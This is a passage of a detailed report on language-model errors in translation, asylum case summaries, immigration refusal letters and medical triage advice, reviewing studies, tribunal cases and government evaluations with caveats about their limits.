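Asylum statements are usually translated into English and medical instructions out of it, so on these figures patients get the worse translations. But patients may find it easier to tell that something is wrong. A Kurdish reader will notice broken Kurdish, whereas a poor translation of a Kurdish statement can still be in good English, which makes its errors harder for an official to spot.

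Aya-101 is from 2024, and the largest commercial models do better. Some of the paper's other figures look doubtful. NLLB-200, a system built only for translation, scored 5.6 when translating into Latin American Spanish but 45.0 into Nigerian Fulfulde, a language with far less text to learn from. A fault in the set-up or labelling seems more likely than a real difference of that size.

### A ChatGPT translation in the asylum tribunal

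On 5 October 2026, the First-tier Tribunal, which hears British asylum appeals, decided *AA v SSHD*. The case involved a witness letter that ChatGPT had translated. Lee (2026), in *AA v SOSHD*, quotes the relevant paragraphs. The witness, known as YR, wrote that he had taken part in political activities with the appellant in Egypt and that the appellant was a distinguished member of the Muslim Brotherhood. When the judge asked how he had produced the letter, YR said he had written it with someone's help and that his daughter had translated it.

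The judge then noticed that the letter ended with an offer to adapt the text into a formal affidavit, add notarial language or make the wording more neutral. A chatbot had evidently added the offer, and nobody had deleted it. YR now explained that he had written the letter in Arabic, used ChatGPT to translate it and asked his daughter to compare the two versions. The judge called it unfortunate that the tribunal had to notice the offer, since the appellant's solicitors had filed the letter.

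No one argued that the letter deserved less weight because ChatGPT had translated it. The opposing representative argued only that YR's evidence went further than the appellant's own account of his political involvement. Nobody identified a mistranslation, and many machine translations get less checking than the daughter gave this one. But a translation that turned "known" into "distinguished" would produce this kind of mismatch between a witness's evidence and an appellant's. A tribunal can rule out such an error only by checking the Arabic. Without the stray sentence, this tribunal would have had no reason to ask about ChatGPT.

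Chat models readily add such remarks. In Qian and Scherrer's first experiments, some models put explanations around their translations, and the researchers had to rewrite the instructions to get cleaner output. Readers can easily recognise a leftover offer of help, but they would mistake an explanatory phrase in the middle of a witness's account for the witness's own words.

### Texting 911 in Arabic and Nepali

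Court and colleagues tried the software at the Ohio emergency call centre that translates text messages automatically. In late September 2025, two of them visited with Arabic and Nepali speakers, who had prepared phrases from real text messages. Both speakers ran into difficulties in their own languages.

The software was supposed to handle only Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used in news and official writing. Arabic speakers usually text in their own dialects instead, and the different words and spellings confused the system. For Nepali, the software recognised only the Devanagari script, but most Nepali speakers in the area belong to a Bhutanese community that texts almost entirely in Latin letters. The Nepali-speaking visitor did not know how to use a Devanagari keyboard.

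The service was advertised as letting residents text 911 in their native language, but some of the county's most common languages were not among the 55 it supported. Court and colleagues had to ask the centre for the list. Messages in non-Latin scripts worked only on AT&T's network. The supplier had given the centre no evaluation data, no human translator checked the output, even afterwards, and nobody was measuring whether the tool shortened response times, its stated purpose.

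The visit produced no error rate, and Court and colleagues could not establish exactly which model the service used. But it did uncover a problem that standard tests would miss because they use standard spelling. Ticona and Anastasopoulos cite a similar finding from a study of health messages in six South Asian languages, in which models including GPT-4o judged urgency less well when people wrote in Latin letters.

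### Questions from refugees in four languages

To help someone who asks a question in Pashto, a chatbot must understand the question, find an answer and write it in Pashto. Taraaz, a non-profit that studies technology and human rights, tested all three steps with Respond Crisis Translation. For the *Multilingual Humanitarian Response Eval (MHRE)* (2025), the team wrote 120 prompts about matters such as healthcare and asylum procedure and gave them to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small. Native speakers then compared the English answers with those in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Kurdish Sorani, making 655 evaluations in all.

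Every model's answers were less accurate, less specific and less useful in other languages than in English. The gaps were largest in Pashto and Kurdish Sorani, and one evaluator called some of the Kurdish output complete nonsense. Other answers were readable but dangerous. A Farsi answer told a political refugee to contact the Iranian embassy, which represents the government the person had fled. Another answer recommended asking the local authorities how to enrol an undocumented child in school, which could expose the family to deportation.

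One prompt came from an undocumented person with chest pain, night sweats and weight loss who could not see a doctor. In every test outside English, including those in Arabic, Pashto and Kurdish, the models listed herbal remedies. In English, Gemini sometimes refused to list them, warned that the symptoms were serious and advised the person to get medical care. A developer testing only in English would have concluded that this caution worked at least some of the time.

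Taraaz also used Gemini 2.5 Flash as an LLM judge to grade the same answers. The human evaluators often marked "unsure" when asked whether an answer was fair, but the judge never did in 655 evaluations. The evaluators found differences in tone and empathy between the languages in 241 cases, and the judge found them in 159. In several cases, the judge credited an answer with a safety warning that it did not contain, so a developer that relied on this judge would have thought the models safer than they were.

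Some of the factual scores are weakly supported, because the evaluators did not always check the organisations and laws mentioned in the answers, and the judge had no search engine. Respond provides human translation and campaigns against unsupervised machine translation, so it has an interest in the result. But the public dataset includes both the judge's and the evaluators' scores, so others can check the comparison. The study tests answers to questions, so it cannot separate translation errors from poor advice. Newer models have replaced all three it tested.

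### Discharge instructions and patient leaflets

The best measurements of translation quality come from medicine, where researchers can compare machine and professional translations of the written instructions patients receive when they leave hospital. Brewster, Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) did this with 20 standard instructions for children's conditions in *Performance of ChatGPT and Google Translate for Pediatric Discharge Instruction Translation*. Evaluators rated ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate about as highly as professional translators in Spanish and Brazilian Portuguese. They preferred the professional Spanish version only 15% of the time.

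In Haitian Creole, 33.3% of ChatGPT's translations contained errors that could matter clinically, compared with 23.3% of Google Translate's and 8.3% of those by professional translators.

Other tests from the ChatGPT-4 period gave mixed results. Kong, Fernandez and colleagues found that at least 90% of sentences were accurate in Spanish and Chinese, with lower accuracy in Russian, and estimated the potential for clinical harm at 6% or less. *A Comparative assessment of ChatGPT vs. Google Translate* (2024) found that ChatGPT mistranslated 24.2% of Vietnamese sentences, compared with 10.6% for Google Translate. But in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, which covered Vietnamese, Albanian and Portuguese, ChatGPT-4 was the only one of three tools that produced no harmful translations. The tests used different documents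 and scoring, so a good result at one hospital may not hold at another.

Professional translators also make mistakes, more often than the phrase "gold standard" suggests. Martos and colleagues had translators score translations of real instructions without knowing whether a person or a machine had produced them. The machine was a dedicated translation system, which the hospital chose over a language model partly because it feared fabrications. The table gives the share of text with errors serious enough to delay care, impair it or harm the patient. The first two columns count short sections, and the last two count whole instruction sheets.

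| Language | Sections, machine | Sections, professional | Whole sheets, machine | Whole sheets, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

More than half of the professionally translated Chinese sheets had at least one such error. A hospital that compares a new tool with a perfect translator is therefore holding it to a standard that its current service does not meet. But the tool's Somali results are so poor that it would fail any reasonable comparison.

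The most encouraging results come from newer models. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 by having them translate 22 leaflets on vaccines and cancer into eight languages. Each model then translated its own work back into English, and a program compared the meaning with the original. On a scale where 1 is identical, Haitian Creole scored 0.955, Tagalog 0.950 and Spanish 0.954. The scores barely changed when a different model did the translation back, and the four models' translations closely resembled one another.

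Haitian Creole had been the clear failure only two years earlier, so this looks like real progress, at least for standard leaflets. But a higher score does not necessarily mean a better translation for the patient. Professional translations scored 0.92 to 0.94 in the same test, below Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.987, probably because a literal translation is easier to turn back into the original English than a natural one. When the researchers compared the models' translations directly with professional ones, low-resource languages scored 0.837, compared with 0.879 for high-resource languages.

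The automatic scores may also miss the most important errors. Anyaegbuna and colleagues warn that an invented dose, or "take" in place of "do not take", could go undetected because most of the sentence stays the same. No bilingual clinician read the translations. The leaflets are public and may have been in the models' training data, although shuffling the sentences made no significant difference in 83% of the combinations of model and language. The test did not include Pashto, Dari, Kurdish or Somali, treated Arabic as a single language, and covered only translation out of English. The researchers say their data cannot support relaxing human review of critical documents.

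### When the urgency changes

A translation can keep the facts but lose the urgency. Ticona and Anastasopoulos tested this with 100 short descriptions of emergencies. A small translation system translated each one into 29 other languages, and Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, rated the urgency of every version. One sentence reported a major gas leak in a residential area and called for immediate evacuation. Llama rated it critical in English and Indonesian, high in Spanish, medium in Chinese, low in Marathi and not urgent in Amharic.

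The translation may have weakened the message, or the model may have understood the language poorly, and the experiment does not fully separate the two explanations. The Chinese translation has a visible fault, because the characters chosen for "major gas" normally mean "the atmosphere". But Llama officially supports only eight languages, and in 16 of the 30 languages it failed to give a valid rating for at least 80% of the scenarios.

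People who rated the same scenarios in English and in Spanish, Greek, Bengali or Hindi were more consistent, according to Ticona and Anastasopoulos. That part of the study had only two native speakers for each language. Each speaker saw half of the scenarios in English and the other half in translation, so a difference between languages could also be a difference between the two speakers. The result is a good reason not to use a small, cheap model to sort emergency messages in Amharic. A separate test would be needed to find out whether a leading commercial model would fail in the same way. Small models are still worth studying because aid organisations with little money and unreliable internet can run them on their own computers.

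### What people would have without the machine

A professional translator is seldom immediately available as an alternative to a language model. *Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare* says that more than 25 million patients in the United States prefer a language other than English, and that hospitals rarely translate discharge instructions in time for them. Martos and colleagues report that the wait for a professional translation is usually several days. *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* says that most patients who prefer another language get their instructions in English, and that clinicians who attempt a translation often use Google Translate without the hospital's approval.

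For a Spanish-speaking parent, a language model's translation is very probably better than what the hospital hands out now. For a parent who speaks Somali or Haitian Creole, this is less clear and depends on what she does next. If she gets an English sheet, she knows that she cannot read it and may phone the hospital or ask a neighbour, but she has no reason to call anyone if she gets a fluent translation that leaves out the rescue medicine.

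The alternative to these tools is often a neighbour or relative. An untrained interpreter may know the dialect and can ask what "mi jefe" means, which none of the tools in these cases did. But they may not know the word for a feeding tube, or may soften bad news, and a woman may not want to describe a rape through her son. None of these studies compared a language model with untrained interpreters, so they don't show which is safer.

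Having a professional correct the machine's draft is often the best option available. *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies* (Brewster, Tse and colleagues, 2025) compared translations in six languages by GPT-4o alone, GPT-4o with a professional editor, and a professional alone. The 42 evaluators, who were linguists, clinicians and family caregivers, preferred the edited version 46.5% of the time and the translation by a professional alone 28.4% of the time. Editing took an average of 7.1 minutes per text, compared with 16.8 minutes for translating from scratch.

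The time saved by editing depended on the quality of the draft. GPT-4o's unedited Armenian draft scored 2.4 out of 5 for overall quality, and editing it took 11.2 minutes, nearly as long as the 13 minutes for a fresh translation. The edited version scored 3.9, above the professional translation's 3.6. The Somali draft was also poor, but editing took only 3.9 minutes, and linguists rated the result below the professional version for completeness and readability. The Somali editors may have trusted the draft too much.

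In asylum cases and police work, a qualified human translator is more often available, and the law may require one. When a Pennsylvania trooper used Google Translate in 2018 to ask a Spanish speaker for permission to search his luggage, the app turned one answer into a sentence about a bear and a coat. According to rpstranslations, the trooper had professionally translated consent forms in his car but did not use them.

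## Wrong facts in summaries and refusal letters in immigration cases

Even when an interpreter translates an asylum seeker's words correctly, facts can disappear or change when a language model summarises the interview. All asylum caseworkers in Britain's Home Office have had a tool that summarises interviews since April 2026. In the first four months, the ministry's specialists checked 203 of its summaries and failed 45. In Canada, the immigration department sent an immunologist a refusal letter that wrongly listed her job duties as wiring control circuits and building robot panels. The letter stated that generative AI had been used and that an officer had verified the text.

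### How an interview becomes a summary

In a British asylum interview, a caseworker asks questions, often through an interpreter, and keeps a written record of the answers. The transcript can be 50 pages or longer, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). The Asylum Case Summarisation tool summarises the transcript for the caseworker who decides the claim. The Home Office has refused to publish the instructions it gives the model, so outsiders cannot tell which facts the summary is supposed to include.

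A summary of an asylum interview cannot restore facts that are missing from the transcript. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) reported on 102 cases that Britain's borders inspectorate had examined. In some of them, caseworkers had asked applicants to limit their answers or had not properly explored important facts.

The model can lose or change other facts. Suppose a man says early in his interview that soldiers arrested him in March, then forty questions later corrects the month to May. He says that "five or six" soldiers came. After his release, a cousin warned him that the soldiers were looking for him again, and he fled. The model's summary might read, "In March, his cousin warned him that soldiers were looking for him. Six soldiers then arrested him."

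The summary leaves out the correction and turns an estimate into an exact number. If the man later says "May" or "five soldiers", he will seem to have changed his story. The summary also puts the warning before the arrest, so he appears to have stayed at home after learning that soldiers wanted him, and a caseworker may doubt that he was afraid. It is easy to get the order wrong because interviews follow the caseworker's questions rather than the order of events, so a model writing a chronological account has to work out the sequence from phrases such as "after that".

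Open Rights Group points out that any summary of an asylum case has to omit, simplify and select. A caseworker's own notes do too, but the caseworker has to read the transcript before writing them. A caseworker who takes over somebody else's interview has only the documents, while one who conducted the interview may also remember what the applicant said. In the inspectorate's July 2025 survey, 73% of caseworkers said they always or often used "interview-decide", an approach in which the interviewer also decides the claim.

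### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office tested the summarising tool in two of its decision-making units. In two others, it tested Asylum Policy Search, a chat assistant that finds and summarises the ministry's notes on conditions in applicants' home countries. In each pilot, some caseworkers used the tool and a comparison group worked without it.

| | Summaries, first phase | Summaries, second phase | Policy search |
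|---|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June | September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60 | 45 | 50 |
| Comparison group | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Survey responses | 26 (43%) | 6 (13%), excluded from the results | 39 (78%) |

Caseworkers in the summary pilot logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. For policy search, caseworkers logged 270 cases with the tool and 214 without it. The Home Office also interviewed 11 users of the summaries and 10 users of policy search.

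Technical specialists checked each summary before a caseworker saw it. They removed 9% for being inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. With the remaining summaries, caseworkers reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, which implies that a review took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 minutes with it.

The summaries did not show where in the transcript each fact came from. The designers had left out references to keep the pilot technically simple, and some users said they saved little time as a result. References would make it easier to check a doubtful date or name, but not to notice a missing fact.

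Of the 26 users who answered the first survey, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly and 65% wanted to keep using the tool, but only 42% thought it gave them the right amount of information. About six people (23%) were not fully confident in the information in the summaries.

Policy search saved an average of 37 minutes per case, 12 before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. Users said the tool gave enough information and references for 82% of their queries. In the survey, 79% were confident that its answers accurately reflected the official notes and 5% were not. The published evaluation has no error rate for these answers, and users could be confident in an answer without checking it.

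The Home Office reviewed a sample of decisions from each group to see whether the tools affected their quality. Similar proportions passed, and reviewers attributed none of the failures in the summary pilot to the tool. The Home Office did not publish the sample sizes. By the inspectorate's count, only 51% of asylum decisions across the main units were satisfactory in the year from April 2024, so a small sample could easily have missed a modest decline in quality.

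The specialists had also removed the summaries they judged to be bad. So the result suggests at most that summaries do not harm decisions when an expert checks every one first. The Home Office acknowledged that the pilots were small and took place in units chosen for their availability, and it recommended a full evaluation after deployment.

### Checks since the rollout

The Home Office gave policy search to all asylum decision-makers in July 2025 and the summarising tool to all caseworkers in April 2026. Specialists no longer check every summary before use. Between April and July they checked 203; 139 passed and 45 failed, according to freedom-of-information answers that Illingworth quotes. A second review of 56 summaries found 30 failures, but it probably included many of the same summaries, so the two counts cannot be added together.

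The remaining 19 summaries neither passed nor failed the first review. Some of them may have gone to second review, which covers summaries that fail or that a specialist flags. If all 45 failures went to second review, the other 11 summaries there must have been flagged, and the specialists may have counted those as neither passes nor failures. That would still leave eight unexplained.

Specialists score each summary on five criteria, but they fail it only if it is "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or scores 2 or below for factual consistency. A low score for relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, does not fail it. A summary that leaves out an applicant's account of torture could therefore pass if everything in it is consistent with the transcript and the specialist still finds it useful for getting to know the case.

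| | 2024 pilots | April–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All, before caseworkers used them | 203 |
| Grounds for failure | Inaccurate, or missing information | Not useful, or factually inconsistent |
| Leaving out key facts | A reason to remove the summary | Lowers the relevance score, but does not by itself fail the summary |
| Result | 9% removed | 22% failed the first review |

According to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, Open Rights Group adds that 15% of the 203 summaries failed the second review and describes both rates as significantly higher than the pilot's 9%. Both are higher, but the specialists used different tests. The newer test is more lenient about missing facts, and that alone should have led to fewer failures. However, summaries can also fail it for being unhelpful, which the pilot's specialists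 may not have counted as a fault.

The figures also depend on how the specialists chose the 203 summaries. If they picked cases that had already caused concern, 22% would overstate the tool's failure rate. If they chose at random, the true rate would probably be within about six percentage points of 22%. The checks give good reason to think that many caseworkers now receive summaries that the ministry's specialists would reject, but they do not establish that the tool has become worse since the pilots.

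The number of such summaries is uncertain because the Home Office has not disclosed how many the tool produces. Open Rights Group's finding that specialists checked 0.3% relies on an estimate of 70,000 cases in four months. If the tool produced only half that many summaries and the 15% rate applied to all of them, about 5,250 would be unfit for use.

### Whether caseworkers still read the transcript

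A bad summary does less damage if the caseworker also reads the interview. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, the Home Office minister then responsible said that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim and cannot use the tool to decide it (Norris, 2026).

Illingworth objects that caseworkers would have spent the 23 minutes saved reading the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. This may overstate the problem, because a caseworker who already knows the outline of a story can read the full version faster. The Home Office says that the tool is also meant to help caseworkers refamiliarise themselves with a case. The pilot's timings don't show whether caseworkers read faster or skipped pages. The Home Office could find out by recording which pages of the transcript caseworkers open and for how long.

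The inspectorate's findings on working conditions make it more plausible that caseworkers skip pages. In its survey, 84% of caseworkers said that senior managers prioritised quantity, and 2% said quality. The Home Office raised productivity targets in July 2025, when none of the main units was meeting its quality target. Under that pressure, even a caseworker without automation bias has little reason to spend the time a summary saves on checking it. None of the users interviewed after the pilot thought the summary had influenced their decisions, but people may not notice when a summary affects what they look for in a transcript.

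According to Illingworth, the only mandatory quality check assesses whether caseworkers considered all the evidence and does not cover the summary itself. Caseworkers can report a bad summary to an email inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If close to 15% of summaries were unfit for use, caseworkers missed nearly all of the faults or did not report them.

### What critics, the ministry and the inspectorate say

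Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools, commission an independent audit and help the applicants affected. It also wants the borders inspectorate to investigate. Its report overstates the problem by saying that the summaries have no quality assurance, since it also describes specialists' checks on them. The criticism fits the policy search tool better. A minister confirmed in August 2026 that testing of that tool had stopped, and Electronic Immigration Network reports that the tool has no equivalent of the checks on summaries.

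Open Rights Group also questions whether the tools save time. It calculated that average monthly initial asylum decisions had fallen by about 42% since April 2026, compared with the same period in 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29%. These figures do not show that the tool slowed caseworkers down. The number of people waiting for a first decision halved in the year to June, so caseworkers may have had fewer cases to decide, and staff turnover has been high. But ministers cannot use the pilot's 23-minute figure as evidence that the whole system has become faster.

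The Home Office told the magazine WIRED that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that AI only helps them navigate interview records and policy information. It also said it regularly monitors the tools and has committed to publishing updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). This reply addresses the charge that a machine decides asylum claims, but not the concern that a caseworker may rely on false or incomplete information.

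Outsiders have had little success getting the missing evidence. In June 2026, the Information Commissioner, who oversees freedom-of-information law, ruled that the Home Office could refuse a request for details of how it evaluated its pilots (*Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). The grounds were that the details concerned the formulation of government policy and information that others had provided in confidence.

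The borders inspectorate has not said whether it will investigate. Open Rights Group says the inspectorate asked the group for more information. The inspectorate told WIRED that it was aware of the concerns but could not confirm which topics it was considering until it published its annual priorities. It also pointed to its earlier finding that the effectiveness and reliability of one tool "were varied".

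That finding is about policy search, and the inspectorate has yet to assess the summarising tool in general use. Inspectors gathered their evidence in the second half of 2025, before the summarising tool was rolled out. Of the 252 caseworkers they surveyed, who could choose more than one answer, 95 said they had used policy search, 38 other AI tools and only six the summarising tool. Inspectors also found that staff had misused general-purpose tools such as Copilot and ChatGPT in decision letters and interviews, although managers said they had dealt with these cases. An audit of the two approved tools would not detect errors from a caseworker's private use of ChatGPT.

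The Home Office may soon need a different model. Open Rights Group identifies the current one as GPT-4o, while WIRED calls it GPT-4. OpenAI told WIRED that it would retire GPT-4 in January. If that includes the version the Home Office uses, the Home Office will have to repeat its accuracy checks, because the old results will not show how often the new model leaves out important facts.

### False facts in refusal letters

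Applicants never see the Home Office's summaries, but they receive the letter refusing their claim. In July 2026, a British judge accused the Home Office of relying on an "AI hallucinated" document when it refused asylum to a Moroccan woman and her child, according to Bot Mutiny. WIRED's report did not identify the tool. A false reference could have come from policy search or from a general-purpose chatbot like those inspectors found staff using.

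Kémy Adé, the applicant in the Canadian case, has a doctorate in the immunology of ageing from Sorbonne University and was working as a postdoctoral researcher and guest teacher at McMaster University in Ontario. Canada's immigration department refused her application, saying her duties did not match the Canadian work experience she claimed. Its letter listed those duties as wiring and assembling control circuits, building control and robot panels, programming and troubleshooting. Adé had never done this work or described it in her application, according to The Gleaner (2026), which drew on the Toronto Star's original report.

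The refusal letter relied on an occupation, real or invented, that was not the applicant's, and it carried a disclaimer about generative AI. Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties* quotes the Star as reporting that the department had used generative AI to help process the application, but not to make or recommend the decision, and that an officer had verified all the generated content. The Star believed this was the first time the department had explicitly mentioned generative AI in a refusal. According to Peoples Gazette (2026), Adé told the newspaper that the decision had left her totally disoriented.

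The AI may have "hallucinated" her job description, as her lawyer said. But these duties all belong to one recognisable kind of work, so the model may instead have accurately summarised the wrong document, such as another applicant's file or a standard description of the wrong occupation.

The department could test these explanations by searching its records for the same wording. If the duties appear in another applicant's file, a mix-up is much more likely than a fabrication. If they don't appear anywhere, the model probably invented them. A record of what the software received and produced would be even better evidence. Her lawyer said he would love to see what the officer saw.

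The cause also affects how easily the officer could have caught the mistake during verification. If the model invented the duties, an officer who compared them with Adé's application should have noticed at once. If the system had attached another person's file, the officer could have compared the duties with that file and found that they matched. To catch that mistake, the officer would have had to check that the file was Adé's or notice that immunologists don't normally wire control circuits.

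## Wrong diagnoses and wrong advice on urgency

A medical chatbot has only what the user types, and usually nobody else sees its answer before the user acts on it. A caseworker who doubts an AI summary, by contrast, can check the interview transcript. Language models usually name the right illness when they are given a complete written case. They do much worse when members of the public describe the symptoms, and they sometimes advise waiting when a patient needs to go to an emergency department. The best evidence of benefit comes from clinics in Kenya, where clinicians made fewer recorded errors when a model checked their notes.

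### Where advice can fail

Suppose a student suddenly gets a very severe headache. This can be a sign of bleeding around the brain, which needs emergency treatment. If he types only "my head really hurts", a chatbot may answer without asking how suddenly the pain began, as a doctor would.

The chatbot may then leave bleeding off its list of possible causes (the differential diagnosis). Or it may include bleeding but still suggest seeing a doctor next week. Advising less urgent care than the condition needs is called under-triage, and advising more urgent care than it needs is called over-triage. Even if the chatbot lists bleeding and advises urgent care, the student may decide that migraine, which it also mentioned, is more likely and go to bed.

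More medical knowledge would improve the list of causes, but the model would still lack the fact that the pain was sudden. Most medical tests of language models don't detect this problem because they use vignettes, written cases that already contain the important facts.

### What happened when people used chatbots

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested real conversations in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Between August and October 2024, they asked 1,298 adults in the UK to play the patient in one or two of ten scenarios, including the student's headache. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

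Three groups each used one chatbot, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right action, working alone |
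|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

In all three chatbot groups, participants' own final answers included a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. If 33% of chatbot users succeeded, the figure for the control group would be about 46%. Participants chose the right action about 43% of the time, with no significant difference between the chatbot groups and the control group. All the groups tended to underestimate the urgency.

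Diagnosis and advice on urgency therefore failed in different ways. The models could nearly always name a relevant condition, but participants often did not get that information. Even with the full scenario, the models were wrong about urgency almost half the time, so better conversations alone would not have fixed their advice.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information needed, and in seven of those 16 the participant added symptoms later. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to discuss. The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain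 in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Participants also had trouble picking out the correct conditions from the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than chance. Two said they had relied on how human or confident the chatbot seemed.

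When the researchers replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. A developer who tested only with simulated patients would have expected far better results than real people got.

The participants were not ill, and a frightened person might describe symptoms more carefully or less so. The scenarios covered common conditions. All three models date from 2024, and although newer models have more medical knowledge, Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether people using them will do better. That probably depends largely on whether the newer models ask the questions a doctor would ask.

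### A man who replaced salt with bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old American who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide, which he bought online and used for three months. Bromide is poisonous in such quantities. He went to an emergency department because he believed a neighbour was poisoning him, then began to hallucinate, and spent three weeks in hospital.

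His doctors never saw the conversation. Judging by the dates, they think he used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4, both long outdated. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. The answer also included a statement that the context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

Bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning products, so the chatbot may have correctly answered a chemistry question when the man meant to ask about food. Or it may have recommended bromide as a food ingredient, or warned him against eating it. The case is good evidence that bromide poisoned him and reasonable evidence that ChatGPT gave him the idea of taking it. Only the missing conversation could show whether the model made an error that would also have misled a careful reader.

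### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it on 60 vignettes for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). The vignettes covered 30 scenarios, each written once with test results and examination findings and once without.

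The researchers ran every vignette in 16 versions, varying the patient's race and gender, whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, and whether the message included a remark that might influence the model's answer, such as a relative's comment playing down the symptoms. This produced 960 answers. The table shows results only for the half of the vignettes that had a single correct level of urgency.

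| Correct advice | Scenarios | Answers | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 4 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 4 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department | 2 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The widely reported figure of 52% under-triage comes from the last row, which covers only two scenarios. ChatGPT Health advised waiting in 28 of 32 answers about an asthma attack and in 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

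The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. In the version with test results, low oxygen and raised carbon dioxide showed that the patient's breathing was starting to fail. ChatGPT Health often noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In the diabetes scenario, all five errors occurred in the version with test results, where some answers described the patient's blood tests and vital signs as reassuring.

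The reviewers prompted the researchers to add four classic emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 answers about them. Combining the two sets of cases lowers the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure estimates how often the product misses emergencies in general, because the rate depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose.

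The figure of 960 answers also makes the test look larger than it was. A reviewer pointed out in the peer review file that the 16 versions of each vignette mostly produced the same advice, so the answers did not amount to 960 separate tests.

The relative's remark had less effect than news reports suggested. eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?* reported that ChatGPT Health was much more likely to suggest less urgent care in borderline cases when family or friends played down the symptoms. Doctors had accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency in these cases. The advice shifted in 13.3% of answers with such a remark and 3.3% without one, but only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care. At most three of the 480 borderline answers recommended less urgent care than the doctors had accepted. The remark made no significant difference in the clear-cut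 urgent cases.

ChatGPT Health was also inconsistent in offering crisis support to suicidal patients. The researchers tested seven scenarios in which a patient described suicidal thoughts, and a message offering crisis support appeared in 41 of 224 answers. For a patient who had identified a method, the message appeared in all 16 answers when the vignette contained no test results and in none when it included them. Blood tests and vital signs do not make a suicidal patient safer, so the difference is hard to defend as medical judgement.

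### Whether the test format caused the errors

The researchers told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose one of four letters for the level of urgency, even if it would normally ask a question first. *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026) argues that this turned a medical conversation into an exam.

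One study tested five models released by early 2026: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers wrote their own 17 scenarios, including cases of asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis. When they replaced the exam format with messages like those a patient might type, accuracy rose from 63.6% to 70.1%.

The strongest evidence came from changing only the form of the answer in the asthma case. Each model answered 25 times by choosing a letter and 25 times in its own words.

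| Model | Advised emergency care by letter | Advised emergency care in its own words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

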